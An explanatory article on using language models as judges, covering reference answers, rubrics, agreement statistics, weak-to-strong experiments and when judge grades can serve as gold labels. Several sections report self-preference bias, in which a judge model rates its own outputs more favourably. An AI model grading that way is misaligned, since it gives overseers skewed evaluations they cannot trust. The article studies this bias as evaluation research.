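# Grading long model outputs against reference answers and rubrics, and whether the grades can serve as gold labels

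## What reference answers and rubrics do, and what a gold label must do

LLM-as-a-judge is the practice of having one large language model grade text that another has written. Developers adopted it because human grading is slow and expensive, especially for answers about law or medicine, which lawyers or doctors have to grade. Older automatic measures count the words that an output shares with a reference answer, but two good essays on the same question may share few words. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study of the practice, rejects such measures for open-ended chat questions. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exam essays, rejects them for legal writing too, because overlap with a reference solution cannot show whether the candidate spotted the right legal issues.

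A judge can grade from the output alone or with help prepared beforehand. That help is usually a reference answer (an answer that someone has accepted as correct or good) or a rubric (a list of criteria written for that one question, often with points attached). Both anchor the verdict to something outside the judge.

### One answer graded four ways

Suppose a user has taken ibuprofen every day for a month for back pain and asks whether it is safe to continue. A model writes a fluent 400-word reply that explains how the drug works, suggests some stretches, mentions the risk to the kidneys, and advises seeing a doctor if the pain lasts. The reply also says that taking the tablets with food removes the risk of stomach bleeding, which is false and may be the most important claim in the reply for this user.

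The simplest judge is given the question and the reply and returns only a score. In Zheng and colleagues' prompt, the judge must consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, then score the reply from 1 to 10. It must determine with no further guidance what a safe reply would contain, whether the claim about food is true, how many points to deduct for a false claim, and what separates a 6 from a 7.

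In a pairwise choice, the judge sees two replies side by side and names the better one or declares a tie. It doesn't need a scale, but it still has to determine whether food protects the stomach and weigh the error in one reply against whatever the other leaves out. Pairwise grading scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. However, Zheng and colleagues suspected that scoring each reply on its own would miss fine differences, and that those scores would drift more when the judge model changes.

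A reference answer can supply facts that the judge would otherwise need, such as a pharmacist's explanation that daily use can cause bleeding with or without food. The judge is told to compare the reply with the reference and find the mistakes, but it must still decide which differences matter. The pharmacist never mentioned stretches, so including them might be a bonus or padding. If the reply had raised a real danger that the pharmacist forgot, the reference would not help the judge assess it. A judge can use a reference when scoring a single answer or choosing between two. In *GPBam*, judges see the legal case, its reference solution and the essay, and give a mark from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. To check how they use that scale, *GPBam* also has them grade the reference solution itself, the reference solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. A sensible judge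 should score the first near the top and the other two near the bottom.

The rubric format breaks the grade into small verdicts. A rubric for the ibuprofen question might run:

- warns that daily use can cause stomach bleeding (+7)
- mentions the risk to the kidneys (+3)
- advises seeing a doctor about pain that lasts (+5)
- states that taking the tablets with food removes the risk of bleeding (−6)

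The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and a program adds up the points. HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI with 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, works this way. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) explains that the judge does not see the points and that, for a criterion describing a fault, "met" means the fault is present. A good reply should therefore get "not met" on those criteria, which is easy to get backwards.

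A rubric sets the criteria and their weights, but the judge still decides whether a reply meets each criterion. In the example, the first criterion is hard to judge because the reply mentions stomach bleeding only to dismiss it. If the judge counts that as a warning, the reply earns 9 of 15 points; if not, it earns 2, a difference of nearly half the scale.

### What goes wrong when the judge works alone

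Zheng and colleagues (2023) described four recurring faults in unaided judges. Position bias is a preference for an answer because of its place in the prompt. When they swapped two similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in only 24%. Length bias is a preference for longer answers. Padding a list with rephrased copies of its own items fooled GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 91% of the time, and GPT-4 9% of the time. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to overrate its own outputs, or those of its model family, more than it overrates others. The study found hints of this but had too little data to establish it. The last fault is not knowing the correct answer, and GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to maths questions in 14 of 20 trials.

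Those models are long obsolete, but their faults persist in newer judges. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found position bias, length bias and self-preference in judges that handle images as well as text, and length bias was a worse problem than position bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) adds that length bias differs between model families, so a correction that works for one provider's judge may fail for another's. *Play Favorites* (2025) collects findings of other biases, including biases toward text that is predictable to the judge model and toward signs of authority.

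A reference answer directly addresses the judge's ignorance. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 solve each maths problem separately and then gave it that solution as the reference, and its grading failures fell from 14 of 20 to 3. Since the reference was its own, GPT-4 evidently often had the knowledge to solve the problem but graded wrongly when it could see a confident wrong answer. Telling it to solve the problem before grading, in the same prompt, left 6 failures. A reference may also reduce length bias somewhat, by showing how much a good answer needs to contain. It doesn't reduce position bias when the judge still compares two answers in one prompt, and there's no obvious reason it should affect self-preference.

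A rubric of yes/no criteria removes position bias between answers, because the judge sees only one answer, and the judge doesn't have to calibrate a numeric scale. Pombal and colleagues give both as reasons for its popularity. Extra words don't raise the score unless they meet a criterion, though a longer answer has more chances to meet one. The judge doesn't need to know a relevant fact if a criterion states it, but this helps only with facts that the rubric's writer thought to include.

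Some papers instead use "rubric" to mean a list of described score levels from which the judge picks one, and position bias reappears in this format. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) treats such a list as a multiple-choice question and finds, across six judges and four datasets, that judges favour options because of their position in the list. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference persists in yes-or-no grading, even when a program can check the criteria.

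### How to tell whether a judge is right

Researchers test a judge by comparing its verdicts with experts' verdicts on the same outputs, a procedure called meta-evaluation. They usually report raw agreement, the share of cases in which the two verdicts match. Zheng and colleagues reported 85% agreement between GPT-4 and human graders, compared with 81% between one human and another, a result that did a lot to get researchers to accept model judges. Those figures exclude ties; with ties counted, they are 66% and 63%. Agreement was about 70% when the two models being compared were closely matched and nearly 100% when one was far better, so a test set made up mostly of easy cases will hide a judge's errors on close ones.

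Raw agreement has a more basic weakness, which shows up when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose an expert and a judge rule on the same 100 criteria:

| | Expert: met | Expert: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: met | 86 | 8 |
| Judge: not met | 4 | 2 |

They agree on 88 of 100, which sounds good. But the expert says "met" 90 times and the judge 94 times, so two raters who handed out verdicts at those rates without reading anything would agree on 0.90 × 0.94 + 0.10 × 0.06, or about 85%. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement and asks how much of the remaining room the judge has filled:

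κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.88 − 0.852) / (1 − 0.852) ≈ 0.19

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, so 0.19 is poor.

Macro F1 addresses the same problem differently. Each verdict's F1 score is twice the number of cases in which both raters gave it, divided by the total number of times the expert and the judge gave it. For "met" that is 172/184, or 0.93. For "not met" it is 4/16, or 0.25. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two scores, 0.59, so the rare verdict counts as much as the common one. The rare verdict is often the one that matters. In the table, the judge passed eight of the ten criteria that the answer truly failed, a false-positive rate of 80%. A judge that always wrote "met" would agree with the expert in 90% of cases, more often than this judge does, but it would have a kappa of 0 and a macro F1 of 0.47.

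Both statistics have flaws. Kappa falls when one verdict is rare, even if the judge's error rates stay the same, so kappas from different datasets are hard to compare. Weighted kappa, which is used for marks on a scale, penalises large misses more than small ones. *GPBam* cites earlier work on German exam scripts in which a panel of three models, given the full grading context, beat its best single member by up to 0.15 in weighted kappa against expert marks.

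### The experiment that needs gold labels

A judge with a few known faults may be good enough for checking whether this month's model is better than last month's. A gold label must meet a higher standard, because it is treated as true when other verdicts or models are tested. The weak-to-strong experiment, for example, which Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), relies on gold labels in this way.

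Their worry was that people will one day have to supervise models whose work they cannot properly check, a million lines of complicated code for instance. Nobody can run that experiment yet with superhuman models, so they shifted everything down a level and let a small model play the part of the human. It has three steps:

1. Train a small model on gold labels, then have it label fresh examples. This is the weak supervisor, and some of its labels are wrong.
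2. Train a much larger model on those flawed labels. This is the strong student.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on gold labels. This is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the larger model can do with proper teaching.

If the student merely copied its supervisor, mistakes included, it would do no better than the supervisor. If it used the flawed labels as a hint about what the task is and relied on its own knowledge for the rest, it could come close to the ceiling. The measure is performance gap recovered:

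PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the weak supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the ceiling 90% and the student 75%, the student has closed 15 points of the 30-point gap, so PGR is 0.5. On text-classification tasks, Burns and colleagues found that GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when taught by a supervisor of roughly GPT-2's level. On predicting which of two chat replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about a tenth.

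This design uses gold labels to train the weak supervisor, to train the ceiling model, and to score all three models on the test. Burns and colleagues could do this because their labels were fixed before any model started. The tasks were 22 text-classification datasets converted to two-way choices, chess puzzles with one best first move, and pairs of chat replies that people had already compared. In the last task, the student read long replies and predicted the recorded human choice, but did not write any replies. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that tasks beyond human evaluation would have no ground truth, but used the labels for the sake of the experiment.

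When the student writes the long answer itself, the dataset has no gold label for it, because the answer didn't exist when the dataset was built. The supervisor, the student and the ceiling would each write a different reply about ibuprofen, and each reply would need its own verdict. Every further training run produces a new batch. Experts could grade them all, but that would be expensive, and experts disagree. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), specialists choosing the better of two outputs agreed with each other 75% of the time in dietetics and 72% in mental health. An unaided LLM judge agreed with them 64% and 60% of the time.

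Gold labels are harder to establish for longer, more open-ended work. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared each of ten pairs of machine-written research reports. Two experts agreed 58% of the time, while the judge agreed with a given expert 68% of the time and matched the majority on eight pairs. Ten pairs is very few (the 95% interval on that 68% runs from 54% to 80%), and a judge that shares most people's leanings can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other without being right about the reports. Still, when two experts agree only a little more often than coin flips would, there isn't much of a fixed label to recover.

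So the judge has to supply the labels, preferably with an anchor. People often don't check how good those labels are. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that most pipelines either treat the judge's output as ground truth or adjust it with rules of thumb, and warns that the results can be biased, especially where the judge performs unevenly. Suppose two systems each meet 60 of 100 criteria, and the judge never fails a criterion that was met. If it wrongly passes 10% of one system's failures and 30% of the other's, it scores them 64 and 72, although they are equally good. If it wrongly passed 30% of both systems' failures, both scores would be too high, but they would be equal. An anchored judge's grades can therefore serve as gold labels only if the judge is accurate, and equally accurate for every system it compares.

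## Reference answers for questions with a correct answer

The judge model itself wrote the first reference answers in this line of work. MT-Bench, the set of 80 two-turn chat questions that Zheng and colleagues published in 2023, includes maths problems. The team tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten of these, showing it two weaker models' answers to each problem in both orders, which made 20 trials. GPT-4's failures fell from 14 to 6 when it solved the problem within the grading prompt (a chain-of-thought prompt), and to 3 when the reference was a solution it had written in a separate call.

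The separate call seems to matter. With the chain-of-thought prompt, GPT-4 could already see the candidates' answers when it began its own working, and in many cases it made exactly the same mistakes. The prompt of Arena-Hard, a later benchmark of difficult user requests, nevertheless has the judge write its own answer first and then compare the candidates with it in a single call. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reproduces this prompt.

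Having the judge solve the problem itself doesn't help if its solution is wrong. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, checked the GPT-4 solutions that MT-Bench supplies as references for its 40 maths and reasoning questions, and found 15 of them wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The area is 3, but GPT-4 dropped a minus sign, got 0, and wrote that the points lie on one line. A judge that relies on this reference will mark every correct answer wrong.

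### Whether the judge could have answered the question

Krumdick and colleagues then tested how much a judge's grading depends on its own ability to answer the question. They used the 40 MT-Bench questions with corrected references, plus 160 new business and finance questions with reference answers written by experts. Six models answered all 200 questions. Three analysts marked each of the 1,200 answers, counting an answer as wrong if any part of it was wrong. Five of the six models also served as judges, with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with the expert's answer.

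Every judge had also taken the exam, so the team could split each judge's grades by whether that judge had answered the question correctly. The table gives the agreement (Cohen's kappa) between three of the judges and the analysts when picking the correct answer from a pair in which only one is correct.

| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own reference | Expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
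| GPT-4o | right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Phi-4 | right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

On questions that Phi-4 couldn't answer, its unaided verdicts were no better than chance. Supplying its own answer as a reference made no difference, unsurprisingly, since that answer was wrong. The expert's reference raised kappa from −0.08 to 0.75. An average over all questions hides most of this effect. GPT-4o answered roughly 70% of the questions correctly, so its accurate grading on those outweighs its poor grading on the rest.

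In the same data, Qwen 2.5 7B with the expert's reference did better than GPT-4o, a far stronger model, with its own reference when the judges marked answers one at a time. Qwen reached a kappa of 0.54 on questions it could answer and 0.56 on those it couldn't, while GPT-4o reached 0.52 and 0.13. When the judges compared pairs of answers, GPT-4o did better on the questions it could answer (0.86 against 0.78), and Qwen's advantage came entirely from the questions the judge couldn't answer.

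Two features of the study make the expert's reference look better than it otherwise would. The analysts had the same reference when they marked the answers, so a judge given it has the same information they had, including any mistakes in it. The team also dropped the 13% of answers on which the analysts reached no clear verdict, so the kappas cover only the clearer cases. Neither is likely to account for a rise from 0.16 to 0.83.

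References written by GPT-4o also worked nearly as well as the experts' own, once people had checked that they were correct. Checking an answer usually takes less time than writing one, and each of the new finance questions took about an hour to create. The same reference can be used to grade every answer that any model gives to its question, whereas an expert's verdict covers only one answer.

### Grading a model that knows more than the judge

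In a weak-to-strong experiment, or in any test of a new model, the judge may know less than the model it grades. Suppose a judge can answer 60 of 100 questions. An older model answers the same 60 correctly, and a newer one answers those 60 and 25 more. The judge can reliably grade the 60 questions it can answer, but the models differ only on 25 of the other 40, where it grades little better than chance without a reference answer.

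A partial remedy is to have experts label a small sample, estimate the judge's bias from it, and correct the rest of the judge's verdicts. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2025) proves that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no such correction can cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half. If a direct estimate takes 1,000 expert labels, an estimate that uses the corrected judge will still take at least 500.

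The proof depends on the judge's accuracy, which an expert's reference raises. Phi-4 is a much better judge with a correct reference than without one. It can also grade models that answer more questions correctly than it does, but only if the reference is correct and Phi-4 follows it.

### When the judge disagrees with the reference

Krumdick and colleagues also deliberately gave judges wrong references, and the judges then rejected many correct answers. A slightly wrong reference could be worse than none, but a random, unrelated one did not have this effect. The judges also passed some answers that contradicted the wrong reference. Most of these verdicts were reasoning errors, such as claiming that two different answers agreed, but in some cases the judge recognised that the reference was wrong and overruled it.

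Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, studied such conflicts systematically by replacing the reference answers to questions from four question-answering datasets with false ones. For a question about the best goalkeeper, the dataset's answer is Gianluigi Buffon. A plausible swap replaces him with another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann. A random swap uses a name of the same type from elsewhere in the dataset, here Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. The team kept only false references that all thirteen of its judges recognised as false.

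They then generated two full-sentence answers, one naming Buffon and one naming the substitute, Lehmann, and paired each answer with each reference. The judge had to mark each answer by the reference provided, so when the reference was Lehmann, it should pass the answer naming Lehmann and fail the one naming Buffon. This task is almost trivial, and the judges were nearly always right with the original references. The table shows the results on SciQ, a set of science questions, where most of the judges lost the most accuracy.

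| Judge | Random swap: original → false reference | Plausible swap: original → false reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

Half of the answers should be graded "correct", so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%. A judge that graded by the truth instead of the false reference would score 0%, because it would reject the answer that matches the reference and accept the true one. Llama's score of 36% means that it sometimes graded by the truth. The most common failure was rejecting an answer that matched the false reference.

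Larger models were no better. For example, Qwen-2.5-32B was more affected than Qwen-2.5-7B. Famous substitutes affected the judges more than obscure ones. Lee and colleagues tried chain-of-thought prompts, worked examples and more detailed instructions, but none solved the problem. They conclude that it is a fundamental limitation of LLM judges, but their results don't quite support that, because GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any dataset, and the version of Qwen-3-30B trained to reason before answering lost 14 points on SciQ, compared with 49 for the ordinary version. These are only two models, but they are the best reasoners in the table, and the newest judges are more likely to resemble them than Llama-3.3.

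A judge that overrules its reference isn't necessarily wrong. A person who knows football might refuse to pass "Joyce John II" whatever the answer key says, and when Krumdick and colleagues' judges overruled a wrong reference, they reached the correct verdict. The danger for gold labels arises when the reference is right and the judge is mistaken, but the evidence on this case is more reassuring. Lee and colleagues ran another test on questions that a judge had answered differently from the dataset, using the judge's own answer as the false reference. Accuracy was almost the same whether the reference was the judge's answer or the dataset's. If both figures come from the same questions, as the design implies, the judges followed a reference that contradicted them about as well as one that agreed with them. GPT-4o's kappa of 0.83 on questions it had got wrong suggests the same. A judge that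 doesn't know the answer is probably unsure of its guess, so it follows the reference.

The remaining risk is with facts that a judge has learned thoroughly but that are no longer true. For example, when an office changes hands and an expert updates the reference, a judge trained before the change may reject the correct new answer. Lee and colleagues' result on famous names suggests that this error is most likely where the old fact was best known.

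### Correct answers that the reference leaves out

References can also be correct but incomplete, and the studies so far would have missed the grading errors this causes. Krumdick and colleagues' analysts could see the reference while marking, and Lee and colleagues defined the right verdict as agreement with the reference. If a judge rejects a correct answer because the reference lacks it, a human marker with the same reference may well reject it too, and the judge's mistake then counts as agreement.

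*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, August 2026) avoided this. In its main test, two annotators saw only the question and the answer, and looked up the facts themselves. The questions were factual, and the judges saw a list of acceptable answers for each. On the 624 answers that the team used to develop its method, a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts passed 5 wrong answers and failed 66 correct ones. Most of those 66 errors occurred where the list of acceptable answers was incomplete.

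So a match with the reference was good evidence that an answer was right, but a mismatch was much weaker evidence that it was wrong. The main test, on new answers from five older question-answering systems, confirmed this. The team estimated that about 30% of the answers labeled incorrect based on the dataset's references were correct, while about 4% of those labeled correct were wrong. Some references were out of date, and a judge given only the old list could not detect this.

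These errors cost a stronger model more than a weaker one. Let *a* be the share of a model's answers that are truly correct, *s* the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, and *l* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The judge will report:

measured accuracy = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)l

On the fresh answers, Feng and colleagues' yes-or-no judge had *s* = 0.198 and *l* = 0.027. A model that is right 90% of the time would score 72%, and one that is right 60% of the time would score 49%. The stronger model loses 18 points and the weaker one 11, because the stronger one has more correct answers for the judge to reject, so the true gap of 30 points shrinks to 23. With these error rates, the judge underrates any model that is right more than 12% of the time.

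That calculation assumes that the judge rejects the same share of each model's correct answers, but it may well reject a larger share of the stronger model's. People who write reference lists include the answers they know or can easily find, and a weaker model's correct answers are mostly of that kind. A stronger model will more often give a newer fact, a more exact one, or a valid alternative that the writer missed. If the judge rejected 25% of the stronger model's correct answers and 15% of the weaker one's, the 30-point gap would shrink to about 16. These two rates are invented, and the argument rests on how people write reference lists rather than on a measurement. If the argument is right, the error grows as models improve, which makes the grades less suitable as gold labels.

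Wrong reference answers add to the penalty. In the triangle question from MT-Bench, GPT-4's reference answer drops a minus sign, so a model that makes the same mistake gets full credit and a model that calculates correctly gets none.

Feng and colleagues show that one-sided errors can reverse a comparison as well as shrink it. They compared several rules for turning a model's stated confidence in an answer into a probability that the answer is correct. They scored each rule by the Brier score, the mean squared difference between that probability and the 0-or-1 label. They first took the labels from exact match, which accepts an answer only if its wording matches the reference. It rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. The rules that won under these labels beat the model's raw confidence by 0.239 points, but were 0.103 points worse than it under human labels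 on the same answers. They had scored well under exact match because they gave low confidence to correct answers with unusual wording, which exact match labelled wrong.

The reversal was weaker in a repeat on new questions, where the difference was 0.017 and its interval included zero. The LLM judges also chose correctly on the pooled pilot answers, though not always within smaller groups. But the reason for the reversal applies to any grader. Each grading error shifts the comparison in proportion to how far apart the two rules are on that answer, so errors on answers where the rules agree have no effect. A judge's average error rate is therefore not enough to tell whether it will pick the wrong winner.

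Feng and colleagues propose a remedy, FactForm, that relies on a match with the reference and looks for other evidence when there is no match. One model call writes search queries from the question alone, so the answer being graded can't influence the search results. A second call condenses the Wikipedia passages into a short note. The judge then fills in a fixed form: whether the answer commits to anything, how it relates to the references, whether the note supports it, whether the judge's own knowledge supports it, and whether it contains a serious error. A program computes the score from the form.

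On the fresh answers, FactForm's strict error was 0.082, less than half that of the yes-or-no judge. Its lenient error was higher, 0.073 against 0.027, so the extra evidence also led it to accept more wrong answers. The average of the two errors still fell from 0.112 to 0.077. The team fixed the method and the criteria for success before anyone labelled the test answers, which makes the improvement more credible than most results that inventors report for their own method. The annotators themselves sometimes disagreed about whether an answer was correct, with a kappa of 0.74.

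### Comparing an answer with the reference

Even when the reference is complete and correct, it can be unclear what counts as a match. If the answer is "12" and the reference is "12 dollars", a person or a model judge might pass it or fail it. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) reports a hand check of 100 maths gradings in which the judges were given the right answer. Gemma-2-27b had a false-positive rate of 15% (here, wrong answers that it passed) and rejected no correct answers. GPT-4o passed no wrong answers but rejected 10% of the correct ones. Every error by either judge concerned units. Gemini 1.5 Pro made the same kind of error less often, with 4% false positives. A prompt instruction on how to treat units might have prevented most of these errors, but a researcher would need to know about the problem first.

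A long answer can be accurate but incomplete. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested several ways of comparing an answer with a reference. One popular method splits the answer into separate claims and checks each against the reference. It catches false claims well but does badly with incomplete answers, because the reference can support every claim in half an answer. Zhang used a dataset of ambiguous questions, whose references cover several readings, and cut the reference answers in half. With this method, GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the halves as incomplete, Gemini Flash Lite 12.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 55.5%.

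The alternative is to split the reference into claims and look for each one in the answer. With this method, the same three judges recognised 87%, 74.5% and 95%. Those figures overstate its advantage, because detecting halved answers requires almost exactly the check this method performs. In a smaller test with model-written answers, it flagged most of the supposedly full answers as incomplete. It was also unclear whether every omission should count. When Zhang labelled 60 examples by hand, with a more relaxed view of completeness, checking the answer's claims agreed better with those labels than an overall judgement did. The choice of method therefore depends on whether a good answer must contain everything in the reference. That is obvious for a one-word answer, but much harder to decide for open-ended instructions, where many different answers can be good.

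Knowing the correct final answer also does little to help a judge decide how many marks to give for flawed working. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared recent judges with experts on solutions written by real students. No judge matched the expert's mark exactly on more than 38% of the solutions, and even the best, Qwen 3.5 Plus, was off by two or more points on 26%. GPT-5.2 was off by that much on 41%. The largest disagreements were most often about how severe an error was. Judges gave partial credit for the steps that followed a miscalculation, while the experts applied their rubric strictly and gave none. Mathematics is usually easy to grade automatically, but only when the grade depends on the final answer.

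### Whether references stop a judge from favouring itself

Zheng and colleagues found hints of self-preference in win rates. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human graders did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but both also favoured some other models. A reference answer might reduce the bias, because checking an answer against a known fact depends less on the judge's preferences. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2024) used the same three models as candidates and as judges, partly to investigate this bias.

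In a narrow test, Mistral 7B, Llama-3.1 70B and GPT-3.5 each answered 100 questions from each of three datasets, then judged all the answers as true or false with the reference answer provided. The questions asked for facts, and in two of the datasets the reference was mostly a name, a date or a short phrase. On those two, the models' agreement with the human majority was often very high, with a kappa of up to 0.93. Agreement was lower on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions and needs fuller answers. For Llama's answers to those questions, kappa was 0.74 when Llama was the judge and 0.78 when Mistral was.

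High agreement is weak evidence about self-preference, because kappa doesn't show the direction of the errors. A judge that overrates its own answers can have the same kappa as one that underrates them. Badshah and Sajjad also combined the three judges by majority vote, and the combined judges never rated a model higher than the human majority did. This result supports voting, but a vote can outweigh one judge's bias without removing it.

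Krumdick and colleagues compared how often each judge passed its own wrong answers with how often it passed other models' wrong answers. On average, the judges passed their own more often in every condition. This self-preference was particularly large when they had no reference or one they had written themselves. The expert's reference reduced it, along with the overall error rate, but did not remove it.

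The judge's own answer is a poor substitute for an expert-written reference, even when it is correct. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges showed more self-preference with their own answers as references than with no reference, and they warn that a reference written by the judge may cause the same bias even after it has been checked. A better way to save the cost of expert-written references is to check answers from a model that is neither the judge nor one of the models being tested, and use those as references.

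## Reference answers and rubrics in instruction following

Instruction-following tests measure whether a model does what a user asked. The requests are often open-ended, so many answers can be good. A reference answer to an open-ended request shows only one of them, so it always leaves out others, whereas a reference for a factual question may cover every correct answer. A rubric instead lists criteria that answers can meet in different ways.

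Suppose an office manager wants a note for the fridge telling colleagues to label their food. It must have at most 40 words, mention that the cleaners empty the fridge every Friday, and avoid the word "please". One model writes a mock obituary:

In memory of Lasagne, who had no label when the cleaners emptied the fridge, as they do every Friday. Your lunch needs your name on it.

Another model writes an ordinary note:

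> Please label your food with your name and the date. The cleaners empty the fridge every Friday and throw out anything without a label.

The obituary meets all three constraints and the ordinary note breaks one, so the obituary follows the instruction better. Suppose the judge also has a reference answer, which is the ordinary note without its first word.

### Telling the judge how to use a reference

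Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested references on tasks where no program can check the answer. In their main prompt, RefEval, the judge sees an instruction, a reference and two outputs, and must choose the output that follows the instruction better. The judge must check whether each output does everything the instruction requires, and compare it with the reference to find factual errors. It must also work out what makes the reference successful and consider how closely each output matches it. The prompt also discourages content that goes beyond the reference.

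The team also wrote a reference-free prompt with the same general rules, so the two prompts differ mostly in whether they use the reference. Under a third prompt, RefMatch, the judge chooses the output more similar to the reference, rather than the better output, and similar wording doesn't count if the output fails the instruction.

With either reference prompt, a careful judge should still choose the obituary, because both prompts put the instruction first. But a judge that overlooks the word "please" has good reason to choose the ordinary note. The note matches the reference almost word for word, while the obituary shares little with it and adds a dead lasagne, the kind of extra content the prompts discourage. The reference avoids "please", but nothing in it shows that this was deliberate.

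### What references add to a judge's accuracy

Shi and colleagues tested judges on 1,385 pairs of outputs for which people had already chosen the better one. LLMBar supplied 100 natural pairs and 319 adversarial ones, in which the worse output has superficial appeal, such as an engaging tone. The rest were 200 expert comparisons from MT-Bench, 411 pairs of summaries written to detailed instructions (InstruSum), and 355 pairs from HREF, a benchmark that includes classification, extraction and rewriting. GPT-4o wrote the references, and the judges were eleven open models that the team considered less capable. Each judge compared every pair in both orders. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human choice.

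| Judge | No reference | RefEval | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.6 | 85.9 | +0.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 83.4 | 84.6 | +1.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 83.3 | 82.4 | −0.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.8 | 85.7 | +4.9 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 80.1 | 84.9 | +4.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 77.3 | 79.5 | +2.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 74.5 | 77.4 | +2.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 72.3 | 77.5 | +5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8 | 79.4 | +7.6 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 63.7 | 73.2 | +9.5 |
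| Mistral-7B | 61.2 | 69.6 | +8.4 |

The weakest judges gained the most, while the three best gained almost nothing or got slightly worse. The average gain in these rows is 4.2 points, which doesn't quite match the 5.4-point gain in the paper's overall averages (73.7% without a reference and 79.1% with RefEval).

The paper's headline gain for RefEval is larger, at 6.8 points, because the baseline is an older reference-free prompt from LLMBar, so some of the gain comes from better instructions. Llama-3-8B scored 60.1% with the older prompt, 72.3% with the team's reference-free prompt and 77.5% with RefEval, so rewording the prompt helped more than twice as much as adding the reference. The wording also affects how much a reference helps. Adding GPT-4o's reference to older prompts with little guidance on how to use it raised average accuracy by only about 2 points.

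RefMatch averaged 77.7%, so weak judges did better by comparing outputs for similarity to GPT-4o's answer than by deciding for themselves which output was better. GPT-4o as a judge did worse with RefMatch (84.6%) than without a reference (86.8%), and scored 87.6% using RefEval with a reference it had written itself. A strong judge apparently does worse when it has to rely on similarity instead of its own assessment.

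Even with GPT-4o's references, none of the eleven judges reached GPT-4o's unaided accuracy of 86.8%. The references may have passed on some of GPT-4o's competence to weaker models. The quality of the references also mattered. On four of the datasets, GPT-4o's references raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy from 83.2% to 85.6%, but references from Tulu-2-7B, a much weaker model, raised it only to 83.4%.

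To test whether better references could help strong judges, one of the researchers edited GPT-4o's references for 23 of the 319 adversarial pairs, without seeing the outputs or the human choices. With the edited references, four judges using RefEval, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, gained 1.6 to 1.9 points, or about five or six pairs. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the team had picked the 23 from pairs that GPT-4o had judged wrongly, so GPT-4o's own score could hardly go down.

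### Whether the gain extends to open-ended requests

RefEval helped most on the adversarial pairs and on HREF, where it added about 7 points to the reference-free score. In adversarial pairs, a reference can show the judge what the instruction required when the worse output looks attractive. HREF's classification and extraction tasks often have only a few acceptable answers, which makes them similar to the factual questions for which references work well.

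The test set provides less evidence about requests like the fridge note. Shi and colleagues left out HREF's brainstorming and open questions, partly because they are more subjective, and kept only the InstruSum pairs on which annotators agreed perfectly. This makes the human labels more reliable but removes many cases in which two quite different answers are both good. MT-Bench does include writing and roleplay. RefEval scored 76.7% there, compared with 70.9% for the team's own reference-free prompt. But HREF's reference-free prompt scored 76.5%, so a differently worded prompt did about as well as a reference.

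Several references can show different ways to succeed, but using more of them improved accuracy only slightly in a test by Shi and colleagues. Judges compared each pair once for each reference, and a majority vote decided the result. Accuracy rose from 81.4% with one reference to 82.2% with three and 82.3% with five. Perhaps the pairs rarely needed more than one example, or perhaps the frontier models that wrote the references all answered in much the same way, so the extra references left out less usual answers.

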